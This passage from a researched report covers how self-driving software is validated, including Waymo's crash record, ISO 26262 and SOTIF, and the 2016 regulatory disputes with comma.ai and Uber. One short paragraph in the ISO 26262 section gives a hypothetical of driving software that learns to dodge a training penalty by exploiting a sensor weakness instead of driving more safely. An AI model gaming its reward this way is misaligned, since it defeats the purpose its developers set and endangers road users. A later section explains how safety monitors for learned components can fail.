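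The main reply is that delaying deployment also kills people. About 108 people a day died on United States roads in 2024. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. On this view, keeping a safer fleet off the road because its victims would be different people means accepting more deaths in total. Koopman and Widen's prediction that the public would object does not rebut this argument, since the public could be wrong.

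Koopman and Widen have a stronger argument from fairness. A pedestrian who never rides in a robotaxi benefits less from the technology than its passengers do, and has not agreed to take on extra risk for their sake. They cite a European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls.

Waymo can meet that condition for broad groups. Its injury crashes are 93% below its benchmark for pedestrians, 86% below for cyclists and 82% below for motorcyclists. These figures make a large shift of risk from passengers to people outside the car very unlikely. They cannot show whether risk has shifted to smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or road workers. At human rates, a group that makes up 1% of injured pedestrians would account for about one crash in the whole 271 million miles, so even a doubling of its risk would be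 practically undetectable.

Before any of these driverless miles exist, someone also has to decide whether to remove the safety driver. Koopman and Widen want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards at that stage. Waymo uses the crash comparisons as a check after deployment and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

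## Safety engineers' objections to validating learned driving software

A company that cannot drive enough miles to prove its cars safe needs other evidence. For ordinary car software, that evidence comes from following the development process in ISO 26262. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) examined how far this process would work for a car with no driver. According to *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Koopman, 2016), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, the two had finished their paper before RAND published its mileage calculation. They had reached a similar estimate of about 401 million miles without a fatal or serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that a car was as safe as New York's taxis.

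### Five problems for the V model

ISO 26262 grades a hazard partly by how well a driver can control it. Koopman and Wagner suggested that without a driver there may be no controllability at all, and they wondered whether the scale needed a new class beyond its worst one. Suppose a car drifts slowly out of its lane on a busy motorway. A collision could kill (severity 3), the situation is common (exposure 4), and an attentive driver can easily steer back (controllability 1). The total of 8 gives grade B. Without a driver, the controllability score becomes 3 and the same drift rises to grade D. An emergency stop button might earn some credit for controllability, but the passenger could be asleep.

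The requirements are also far more complex than those for brakes. Even "stop at a red light" becomes unclear when a police officer waves the car through or the light has been stuck on red for ten minutes. Koopman and Wagner recommended starting with a narrow operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to drive, and widening it in phases. A company might begin on dry streets in daylight, which would postpone the requirements for snow, but its cars would still need to handle police officers directing traffic.

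Some driving software also behaves differently each time it runs. Koopman and Wagner gave the example of a path planner that generates possible paths at random, scores them and picks the best. Engineers can reuse the same random numbers when they test the planner alone, but in a moving car small differences in the starting conditions can change the result. Suppose a planner passes too close to a cyclist in one run out of 50. An engineer changes the code and then sees 20 clean runs. That would happen about two times in three even if the change had done nothing. The engineer would need about 150 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

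With learned components, the training data become the requirements in practice, so gaps in the data become gaps in the requirements. People are poor judges of which gaps matter, because a network may respond quite differently to two scenes that look almost the same to a person. Koopman and Wagner's slides show pictures of a car and a bus that networks stopped recognising after changes so slight that the slides magnify them. A tester who has watched a car stop for one bus therefore cannot assume that it will stop for the next.

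Finally, the car has to keep operating after a failure. An antilock system with a fault can switch itself off and show an amber light, since the driver can still brake without it. A driverless car on a motorway has no one to take over. Koopman and Wagner proposed a "safing mission", in which a simpler backup system spends a few seconds bringing the car to the roadside or to a stop in its lane. The short duration makes a failure of the backup much less likely. If the backup fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance of a failure during a ten-second stop is about 1 in 360,000. This assumes that the backup was working to begin with and that the original fault has not disabled it too.

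### Why repeated testing and patching falls short

Koopman and Wagner used the phrase "test-fail-patch-test" for the cycle in which a team drives until the car does something wrong, fixes the fault, and drives again. The cycle improves the car, but without a requirement or design behind each test, a pass may show little beyond the case tested. The V model provides that link, which gives engineers reason to think a pass also covers cases they did not try. A patch that involves retraining can also disrupt behaviour that was fine before, and if the software behaves randomly, it is hard to tell whether the patch worked.

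Repeating old tests catches some of this. Mike Ellims, whose message Koopman forwarded to the list, understood that Google reran all its past driving in simulation after a software change. He doubted that formal proof, which another engineer had suggested, would help much. He thought one could prove that a learning algorithm did what its designers specified, but not that it had been taught correctly or completely.

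Koopman and Wagner wanted engineers to design some tests specifically to find failures. One such method is fault injection, in which engineers feed software corrupted or impossible data and watch what happens. Engineers on one robotics project found failures when clocks jumped or ran backwards, when software accepted stale data, and when arrays were too small for the images. In Koopman and Wagner's experience, fault injection commonly exposed defects that extensive field testing had missed. Most of these defects were ordinary programming mistakes, though, and a car without them can still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

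Les Chambers, an engineer whose reply appears in Gleirscher (2016), thought others in the discussion had underrated simulation. He argued that enough computing power could expose a sensor system overnight to a few hundred years' worth of people, buses and paper bags, and he wanted developers to borrow special effects from the film industry to make the scenes realistic. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, accepted that simulation could cut costs but thought it unlikely to be enough, even combined with difficult test scenarios. They wanted more realistic tests to check the assumptions behind less realistic ones. For example, if a simulator assumes that light rain barely affects a laser sensor, checking that assumption in real rain on a test track would be more informative than repeating a sample of the simulated drives there.

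They also wanted vehicles to pass "the right tests for the right reason", and to have points in their design where engineers could observe what the software was doing. A pedestrian detector might score well because most test pictures with pedestrians happen to be brighter than those without. Salay and Czarnecki would have prohibited such a detector, since they required every feature a model uses to be causally connected to its output.

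### Where machine learning meets ISO 26262

Koopman and Wagner began with the vehicle, whereas Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, began with the text of the standard. They found five areas, some more serious than others, where machine learning needs different treatment.

A driver may stop watching the road because the steering assistance works so well, and may gradually lose the skill to take over. The standard does not count this as a hazard because nothing has malfunctioned, and calling it misuse is too simple. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition, and ISO was already preparing the SOTIF standard. Salay and colleagues were less worried about software that learns to avoid a penalty without driving more safely. For example, a car penalised in training for following too closely might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer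 register the gap. Engineers can trace even this strange failure to a fault in how they set up the reward, so the existing rules cover it.

Learned software can have faults that conventional programs do not, such as a badly chosen network structure or a bad training set. But these faults lead to a familiar kind of failure, a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues concluded that the standard's failure analysis still applies and that developers mainly need better tools for finding the faults.

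**Training sets.** The difficulty here is the missing specification. Salay and colleagues proposed partial specifications rather than a ban on functions that nobody can fully specify. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, software can reject any taller detection. Other properties are harder to write down. Salay and Czarnecki tried "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head", which leaves out many wheelchair users and still requires someone to specify a leg. For hazards with a high ASIL, Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better data alone would bring the error rate low enough. They also wanted fault tolerance, such as two recognisers with different training data whose disagreement signals a possible error.

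**Extent of use.** A developer can train one network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage this, because the standard relies on dividing a system into stable parts that people can examine separately. Any parts that emerge inside the network may change arbitrarily after retraining. In some cases the network also needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed structure.

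Of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units, about 40% do not apply to a learned component. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. Many others do apply, such as fault injection, which engineers can do by breaking links or changing weights at random. However, most of the applicable techniques that the standard highly recommends are for the lower ASILs, so they help least with the most dangerous hazards.

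### How many of the 83 methods carry over

Salay and Czarnecki extended this work in 2018 to all 83 methods in the software part of the standard. They published weighted shares for verification and testing but no single total. The count below is based on their assessments of the individual methods, and some borderline cases could be counted either way.

| What happens to the method | Number | Examples |
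|---|---|---|
| Needs no special treatment, because it concerns the architecture or the assembled software | 31 | Integration tests |
| Applies to a learned component, sometimes with a different technique | 14 | Fault injection, error recovery |
| Applies as far as a partial specification exists | 8 | Plausibility checks, tests based on requirements |
| Depends on ways of analysing networks that were still being researched | 11 | Walk-throughs, measures of code coverage |
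| Does not apply directly | 19 | Style guides, limits on pointers |

On this count, 45 of the 83 carry over without a partial specification, but 31 of those concern the software around the network. These 31 carry over because Salay and Czarnecki assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside individual components. Far fewer of the 83 would carry over if a single network did all the driving.

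### A simple monitor for a learned component

Koopman and Wagner's main remedy avoids certifying the learned software by splitting the system in two. The learned software, called the actuator, drives the car and usually does so well. The monitor is conventional software, developed to a high ASIL, that shuts the actuator down if its outputs or the vehicle's state become unsafe. All the safety requirements fall on the monitor, so a mistake by the actuator should at worst cause an unnecessary stop.

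They had tried this on an unmanned vehicle called APD, where the monitor shut the vehicle down if it went too fast. This case is close to ideal because the rule takes one line to write, a speed sensor is easy to check, and it does not matter how the learned software reached its decision. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise recommends monitors because they reduce how much of the system people need to trust highly.

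Salay and Czarnecki showed how the idea might extend to pedestrians. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they thought engineers could specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" using radar, laser sensors and signal processing. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a monitor that stops the car for all obstacles also protects pedestrians. The learned classifier can still help the car drive smoothly and predict what people will do. The substitution fails if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit, but that must be very rare.

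### Where the monitor fails

None of this works unless shutting down is safe. Chambers had used monitors on chemical reactors in the 1970s, where cutting the power let springs close the valves, and that was often enough. He pointed out that cars are far more complicated. Koopman and Wagner's safing mission is meant to make shutting down a car safe, but it adds another automated system that has to steer, brake and avoid traffic, if only for a few seconds.

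Perception is the more fundamental problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception output without checking it. Suppose the perception network misses a pedestrian and the planner chooses a path straight through her. A monitor that uses the network's list of objects will approve the path because it avoids everything on the list.

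The monitor therefore needs its own view of the road, and that view must be better at higher speeds. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 93 metres from 110 km/h. At 93 metres, the monitor has to distinguish a stopped car from an overhead sign or a drifting plastic bag. Braking for all of them would make the car unusable, and it may be hit from behind, but a monitor that ignores doubtful objects will eventually fail to brake for a person.

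*Certified Control* (2021) generalises this into a choice of two out of three desirable properties for a monitor: being verifiable, tolerant (it does not intervene needlessly) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions). A monitor could be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening, but achieving both seems to require sophisticated perception. That may make the monitor too complex to verify, which is the same problem as with the component it was supposed to check.

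Separate software is not enough to make a monitor independent either. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that the monitor and the component it guards can fail together if they rely on similar input data. Mud on a shared sensor, for example, could leave both without usable data.

Salay and Czarnecki also considered the Simplex architecture, which uses the conservative software only when the network reports low confidence. Their example of a fallback rule is to treat anything under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. A car that always followed this rule would be impractical, but one that followed it only when confidence was low might drive reasonably well. This design fails when the network is wrong but reports high confidence, because the fallback is never triggered. Salay and Czarnecki noted that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs.

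Ten years after Koopman and Wagner's paper, researchers had not solved this problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of monitors as "a major bottleneck". It proposes that the learned component and the monitor exchange information in both directions, and reports that this improves performance while preserving formal safety guarantees. Such guarantees still hold only if their assumptions about what the sensors can detect are correct. Monitors seem well worth having for speed limits and nearby solid obstacles, but they leave much of the perception problem unsolved.

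### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that the standard was written for another kind of software, so failing to fit it is weak evidence that the software is dangerous. The critics concede much of this. Salay and colleagues found that the techniques are biased towards languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a series of commands. The same bias makes it hard to accept functional programming, which is mature and which few people would call unsafe for that reason. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), several of them from the chip maker NVIDIA, likewise write that automotive software safety standards "have not fully evolved" to address machine learning.

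The reply works well against an objection that only counts the methods a neural network can't follow, because having no variable names doesn't make a network dangerous. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could achieve it in other ways. The purpose of the variable-name rule, for instance, is to prevent confusion that might hide a bug.

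This argument works less well against the missing specification, which would be a problem under any standard. Developers might argue that a network should be judged like hardware. ISO 26262 tolerates a very low rate of random hardware failures because no one can eliminate them, but Salay and Czarnecki read it as treating every failed software test as serious. Permitting a low error rate for networks would require measuring that rate, which for rare fatal errors would again take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

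When learned driving software doesn't fit the standard, engineers lack evidence that it is safe, though this doesn't show that it is dangerous. Waymo's injury record now supplies some of the missing evidence, but only for a service that is already driverless. In 2018 the field had little that could replace the standard's checks, and Salay and Czarnecki observed that most good practice in machine learning had not yet been agreed on or written down.

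## Software-company practice and automotive safety engineering in conflict

Safety engineers wanted evidence that a system was safe before it reached the public. Many companies that built driving software instead followed a common software-industry practice of releasing a product early, watching how it failed and sending out a fix. Two of them came into conflict with regulators in late 2016. Comma.ai, a San Francisco start-up, cancelled its first product when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for evidence that it was safe. Uber, the ride-hailing company, put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a state permit and withdrew them a week later.

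### Comma.ai's driving kit

George Hotz, who ran comma.ai, planned to sell a device called the comma one for $999, plus $24 a month for over-the-air software updates. It would steer and brake certain Hondas while the driver watched the road. *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators* (Lienert and Somerville, 2016) describes a test drive he gave two Reuters reporters in September 2016. The device lost contact with the sensors that locate other cars, and Hotz had to leave the freeway, restart the car and reboot the device. He also had to grab the wheel on freeway on-ramps. He blamed an "alpha build", an early prototype, but still planned to start selling the device before Christmas.

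On 27 October, NHTSA sent Hotz a letter and an order to answer 15 questions by 10 November or risk a fine of $21,000 a day. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) goes through them one by one. NHTSA made some simple requests, such as for the installation instructions, but also asked what the device would do in a car it did not support and how it affected compliance with the federal rule on rear-view mirrors. In the two most demanding questions, NHTSA in effect asked for an operational design domain and the evidence for it: the roads, speeds, traffic and weather in which the car could operate safely, and the testing or analysis that supported the answer.

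Hotz answered on Twitter the next day, complaining that NHTSA had opened "with threats" and had not attempted a dialogue (Fortune, 2016). He said he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers, and he cancelled the product.

NHTSA had urged Hotz to delay sales until he could ensure that the device was safe, and warned that it could prohibit the sale of a defective one. It had not told him to cancel the product. Tatarevic thought comma.ai could have answered all of NHTSA's questions in a day. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* blames poor communication between Silicon Valley and government, and suggests that the requirement to answer under oath helped to scare Hotz off. Templeton, who was more critical of the regulator, argued in *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* that Tesla's Autopilot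 would never have got started under such a regime. He also thought Tesla could answer many questions that comma.ai could not, because Autopilot was not purely a machine learning system.

Templeton is probably right that the questions were hard. Tatarevic expected comma.ai to take its evidence from its test car's logs, but such logs mostly show that the car handled the roads it happened to drive on. But a company that cannot say where its product works has a good reason not to sell it yet. Hotz had a better complaint about consistency, because NHTSA told him it was "insufficient" to say that the driver kept full responsibility, while many carmakers, as Lienert and Somerville point out, relied on the same disclaimer.

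### Uber's week in San Francisco

Uber launched its self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December. California's DMV ordered it the same day to stop until it had a permit (Reuters, *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The DMV's chief counsel threatened legal action (ITPro, *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*, 2016), but Uber carried on. It argued that the permit rules covered only fully autonomous vehicles and that its cars were closer to the driver assistance already on sale (Reed, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*, 2016).

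Uber had a point, because a Tesla owner could use Autopilot on the same streets with no permit or special training. Uber also argued that its cars had a driver present, but this was a weak argument because California's test rules already required a safety driver. Twenty other companies had taken the permit, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Uber has Removed its Self-driving Cars from San Franciscos Roads* (2016). A permit would have required Uber to report its crashes and disengagements.

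On 21 December, the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. KQED reports that the DMV's director still welcomed Uber's participation in testing, and that Uber had warned it might move to places with friendlier rules. Uber stopped the trial and said it was looking for somewhere else to use the cars.

Uber must have accepted the permit system later, because it filed a disengagement report for 2018. That year, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after warnings from inside the company.

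NHTSA asked for evidence and did not get it, the DMV used its power over vehicle registration to stop Uber, and neither regulator ever judged the software.

### How the working practices differed

The table gives the typical habits of each side. Plenty of companies fell somewhere between them.

| | Software company | Automotive safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Developers work many of them out as tests and users reveal what is missing | Engineers derive them from a hazard analysis before writing code |
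| Software changes | Frequent, including updates to products already sold | Infrequent after production starts, with an analysis of what each change affects |
| Power to stop a release | Usually the people who run the product | An independent assessor can recommend rejection |
| Evidence | The product works in demonstrations and for its users | Hazard analyses, with tests traced to each requirement |
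| After a near miss | Fix the fault and release again | Find the cause and look for the same weakness elsewhere |

An engineer following the V model would have settled where the device could operate before designing it, whereas NHTSA was asking Hotz about this roughly two months before he planned to sell it. According to The Robot Report, Hotz measured success by "shippability", and by that measure only Tesla had succeeded. He could also launch or cancel the product largely on his own judgement, but for hazards graded D, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the development department's management.

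The software approach has a real advantage when nobody can write a complete specification, because engineers then have to discover some requirements by trying the system out, and the V model offers no good way to do that. A company that can correct a mistake overnight is also better placed than one that needs every owner to visit a dealer. The disagreement is about who is exposed to the risk while the company is still discovering what the system needs to do.

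Neither tradition handled near misses well across the industry. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020), who worked on automated vehicle safety at RAND, warned that competition turns safety tests into trade secrets and that publishing a problem can threaten a company's existence. They wanted companies to send details of every accident to competitors and regulators, and suggested copying aviation, where people can report safety problems without punishment. They noted that a car could meet every federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards did not cover automated driving. Careful internal review therefore mattered a great deal, but a carmaker, like a software company, could neglect it.

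### The argument for early deployment

The argument for moving fast is that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra, who had helped calculate how little test miles prove, worked with David Groves on a model of this effect, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017). The user supplies the assumptions, including how fast people adopt automated cars, how safe the cars are at launch and how quickly they improve. The model then estimates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. It does not predict whether the assumptions will come true.

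RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-launch scenario, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures in *The Enemy of Good* and report that waiting until cars were 75% or 90% better than human drivers never saved more lives in the long run. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Launching early also saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands"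 of lives*.

Hardly any of this gain comes from the first cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done 1% of the driving, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. Most of the 1.1 million lives would be saved only if the cars became much safer and spread widely, and the advantage of launching early over waiting depends largely on whether it makes that happen sooner. Kalra and Groves assumed that it would, because the software learns from driving. They conceded that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible.

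Waymo's record suggests that making automated cars much safer than human drivers before putting them into general use was more plausible than some had thought. Its injury crash rate was already far below the human benchmark after 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the about three trillion miles people drive in the United States each year. Waymo tested on public roads to get there, but it did not first need to put cars that were barely better than human drivers into general use.

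Another problem was that nobody could tell when a car had become 10% safer. Detecting that improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles, according to the formula in *Driving to Safety*. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to know when cars had reached a given level of safety. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives. RAND discloses that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and states that he had no influence on the work.

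In any case, the argument would not have justified what comma.ai and Uber did in 2016. It applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and neither company had shown that its cars were.

### Road users who had not agreed to take part

People who try an unfinished app usually bear the consequences themselves, but Patrick Lin argues in *Entrepreneur* that an unfinished car may harm people who aren't using it. Some San Francisco residents put it more strongly in public comments collected in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). One wrote that companies were using the city as a laboratory and its people as "lab rats". These comments aren't evidence of what most residents thought, but the complaint's validity doesn't depend on how many people share it. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a co-author of a book on automated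 driving who believes that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths.

Road tests could not happen if they required consent as drug trials do, because a company cannot ask everyone who might cross the street. People also share the road with learner drivers without being asked. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) accepts that companies have to test on public streets at some risk to others. It proposes that companies share detailed safety data from those tests so that the whole industry learns from each failure.

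The objection is much stronger when a company could have learned the same thing without hurting anyone. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), the safety engineer told Congress that industry standards already contained lessons from airline crashes, and that companies that ignored them would learn those lessons again "in blood". He thought pressure from investors encouraged companies to cut corners and hope to be lucky, and he wanted the government to make companies follow the industry's own standards. Koopman had a stake in this proposal because he was the main author of one such standard, UL 4600, but his point about avoidable harm does not depend on which standard a company follows.

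Koopman was not against road testing either. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) outlines a safety case for it, which has to show how the software is likely to fail and how well safety drivers would catch those failures. Better software does not necessarily make a test safer, because a driver who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may react late to a failure.

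### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Established carmakers had serious trouble with software too. In the *Bookout* case, two families sued Toyota in Oklahoma, claiming that a car had accelerated by itself and crashed. The passenger died, and the driver spent five months recovering. Before the trial, a Toyota spokeswoman said the company's electronics could not cause unintended acceleration in any real-world scenario (Claims Journal, 2013).

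The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013. It awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, as the plaintiffs' software expert recounts in Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. Koopman (2014), who also testified for the plaintiffs, writes that the verdict rested on expert opinion that defects in the throttle software and its safety architecture had caused the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyer credited the verdict partly to two skid marks, which he said showed that the driver was braking (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013).

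It is still disputed whether software caused this crash, and the verdict alone cannot settle the question. NASA had investigated Toyota's throttle system and found no specific software defect that caused unintended acceleration. The plaintiffs' expert said his team had found one, but an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) calls the theory put to the jury "not credible".

The case dates from 2008, three years before ISO 26262 was published, so it doesn't show that the standard failed. But it is a good reason not to assume that a company with decades of experience building cars will build safe software. Toyota's flat denial also left little room for the possibility that its engineers had missed something.

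### What each side adopted

Comma.ai later developed openpilot, a driver-assistance system whose code outside users help to write. The company's *Safety* page calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient", which is close to what NHTSA had told Hotz in 2016. Openpilot monitors whether the driver is paying attention. The company also claims in *openpilot Documentation* that the system follows ISO 26262 guidelines, but this claim is not an independent assessment.

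Comma.ai also separated the safety checks from the learned software. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that a layer of code limits the commands that reach the car, so none of the functional safety depends on the neural network. This layer resembles the simple monitor that Koopman and Wagner recommended. The design suits openpilot because a supervising driver can take over whenever the system does nothing. The company kept the software industry's practice of running automated tests on every code change.

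Uber moved further towards safety engineering, and after the Tempe crash it published a framework for a safety case. Some carmakers bought software companies. General Motors acquired Cruise in 2016, after Cruise had dropped its plan for an add-on driving kit. Carmakers also took up over-the-air updates, which let them change a car's software after selling it, but Koopman warned Congress that frequent updates would overwhelm a regulator that managed safety mainly through recalls.

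## SOTIF: hazards without a malfunction

In 2016, ISO began work on a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. If a car's camera works perfectly but the software mistakes a road sign for a stopped vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway, there is no malfunction to analyse under ISO 26262. As ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to the new standard, ISO 21448, the older one assumes that the intended function is safe.

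ISO was revising ISO 26262 at the time and could have tried to cover these hazards there, but it put the methods for finding them in a separate SOTIF document that complements ISO 26262. ISO accepts that such a weakness could be called a systematic fault, meaning a mistake in the design, but it considers the remedies different. Engineers remove an ordinary fault by making the car behave as intended. If the intended behaviour is itself inadequate, they first have to discover which situations it cannot handle.

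### The 2019 and 2022 documents

The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a publicly available specification (PAS). ISO issues a PAS early to meet market demand and withdraws it if it has not become a full standard within six years (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*). The 2019 version was meant for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the industry's automation scale, where a human driver watches the road throughout. Developers could also consider it for more automated cars, but ISO warned that these might need additional measures.

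The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022 and is 181 pages long. It covers driving automation levels 1 to 5. At level 3 the system drives but a person must be ready to take over, and at levels 4 and 5 it doesn't need anyone to take over. ISO reworked the definitions and added a clause on monitoring cars after release. It already lists the standard as due for revision.

The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who falls asleep while using hands-free assistance. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and functions with well-established tests, such as airbags.

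### How a weakness leads to an injury

A hypothetical robotaxi approaches a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing, much as the pedestrian did in the 2018 Tempe crash. The robotaxi has two weaknesses. Its developers required it to expect pedestrians at crossings but wrote nothing about people who cross elsewhere, which ISO calls an insufficiency of specification. Its neural network was also trained on few images of people walking beside bicycles at night, and it sometimes labels them cyclists. ISO calls this a performance insufficiency, a term that covers any technical limit that contributes to dangerous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example.

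Neither weakness does harm until the car meets a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. Here the triggering condition is the combination of the darkness, the bicycle and the place where the woman crosses. The network labels her a cyclist, and the car predicts that she will ride along the edge of the road, so it doesn't slow down. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) stress in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that omissions like this make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. Whether the woman is hurt then depends on whether she is in the car's lane when it arrives and whether she can get out of the way.

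### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts every relevant scenario by whether the developers know about it and whether it makes the car behave hazardously.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Example for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian on a lit crossing, for whom the car stops in every test |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | The woman with the bicycle, once engineers have noticed the wrong label |
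| 3 | No | Yes | The same woman, before anyone has thought of her |
| 4 | No | No | A man pushing a wheelbarrow, for whom the car would stop, although nobody has checked |

Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing the car's response moves it to area 1. Retraining can move a scenario from area 1 back to area 3, where it stays until somebody repeats the test.

Diagrams of the process usually show areas 2 and 3 shrinking, which can mislead. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Removing a thousand very rare scenarios from area 3 could reduce risk less than removing one that happens every week.

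### The process, step by step

The developer first specifies what the car should do and under what conditions. The hypothetical robotaxi should carry passengers around a city by day and night at up to 70 km/h.

Analysts then list dangerous things the car might do even if it meets its specification. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) removes a behaviour from this list if people can generally control its consequences or if it generally hurts nobody. Failing to slow for a person in the lane stays on the list, because the pedestrian may not be able to get out of the way and the collision could be fatal. The analysis must also cover situations outside the operational design domain, since the car may end up in one.

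For each behaviour that remains, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, the level of risk it will treat as reasonable. The standard allows several bases for this criterion, such as doing no worse than a comparable existing system or reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In its worked example, an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The human figure comes from dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. This criterion is strict in one respect, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision.

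The robotaxi's developer might find that human drivers hit one person crossing in the dark for every 50 million km they drive at night, and adopt that as its criterion. (These numbers are invented.)

Engineers next search for weaknesses and triggering conditions. They can work through the requirements, the limits of each sensor, accident records and experience from earlier vehicles. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) found 103 scenarios that could cause a hazard, of which only 55 were relevant to SOTIF. Most of the others involved faults in control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 covers. For the robotaxi, accident records would show that people cross the road away from crossings at night, and a review of the training images would show how few contain somebody pushing a bicycle.

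The engineers also have to estimate how often this leads to danger. ISO 21448 separates the chance of meeting a triggering condition from the chance of being in a situation where the resulting behaviour could hurt someone, and it requires developers to account for any dependence between them. Suppose that on one night trip in 1,000 somebody pushes a bicycle across the road in front of the car, and on one in 100 somebody on foot is in the car's lane away from a crossing. An analyst who multiplied these chances would expect both together on one trip in 100,000. But anyone pushing a bicycle across the road in front of the car is also on foot in its lane, so both occur together on one trip in 1,000, which is 100 times as often as the analyst expected.

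If the risk is too high, the developer changes the function or restricts where and how the car may drive. For the robotaxi, it could:

- add night-time images of people with bicycles to the training data
- make the car slow for any object moving towards its lane, whatever the label
- limit the car to 50 km/h after dark
- stop operating at night

Under the braking assumptions used earlier for the monitor, limiting the car to 50 km/h shortens its stopping distance from about 41 metres to 23. The standard also allows the system to hand control to a human, but this isn't possible in a driverless car. After any change, the developer updates the specification and starts the analysis again.

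A ban on night driving could solve the problem only if it were enforced. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that an automated car must enforce the ban itself, because there may be no human to judge when conditions have become unsuitable. The car would have to refuse trips that would end after sunset, and also cope safely if a traffic jam kept it out until dark.

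The developer then chooses test methods and sets validation targets, the results that would show the criterion has been met. For known scenarios, engineers first check each part of the system separately. They measure how far away the sensors detect a person with a bicycle in the dark, give the planning software correct data about that person to see whether it commands braking, and confirm that the brakes respond as commanded. Then they test the whole car on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, varying the clothing, walking speed and angle.

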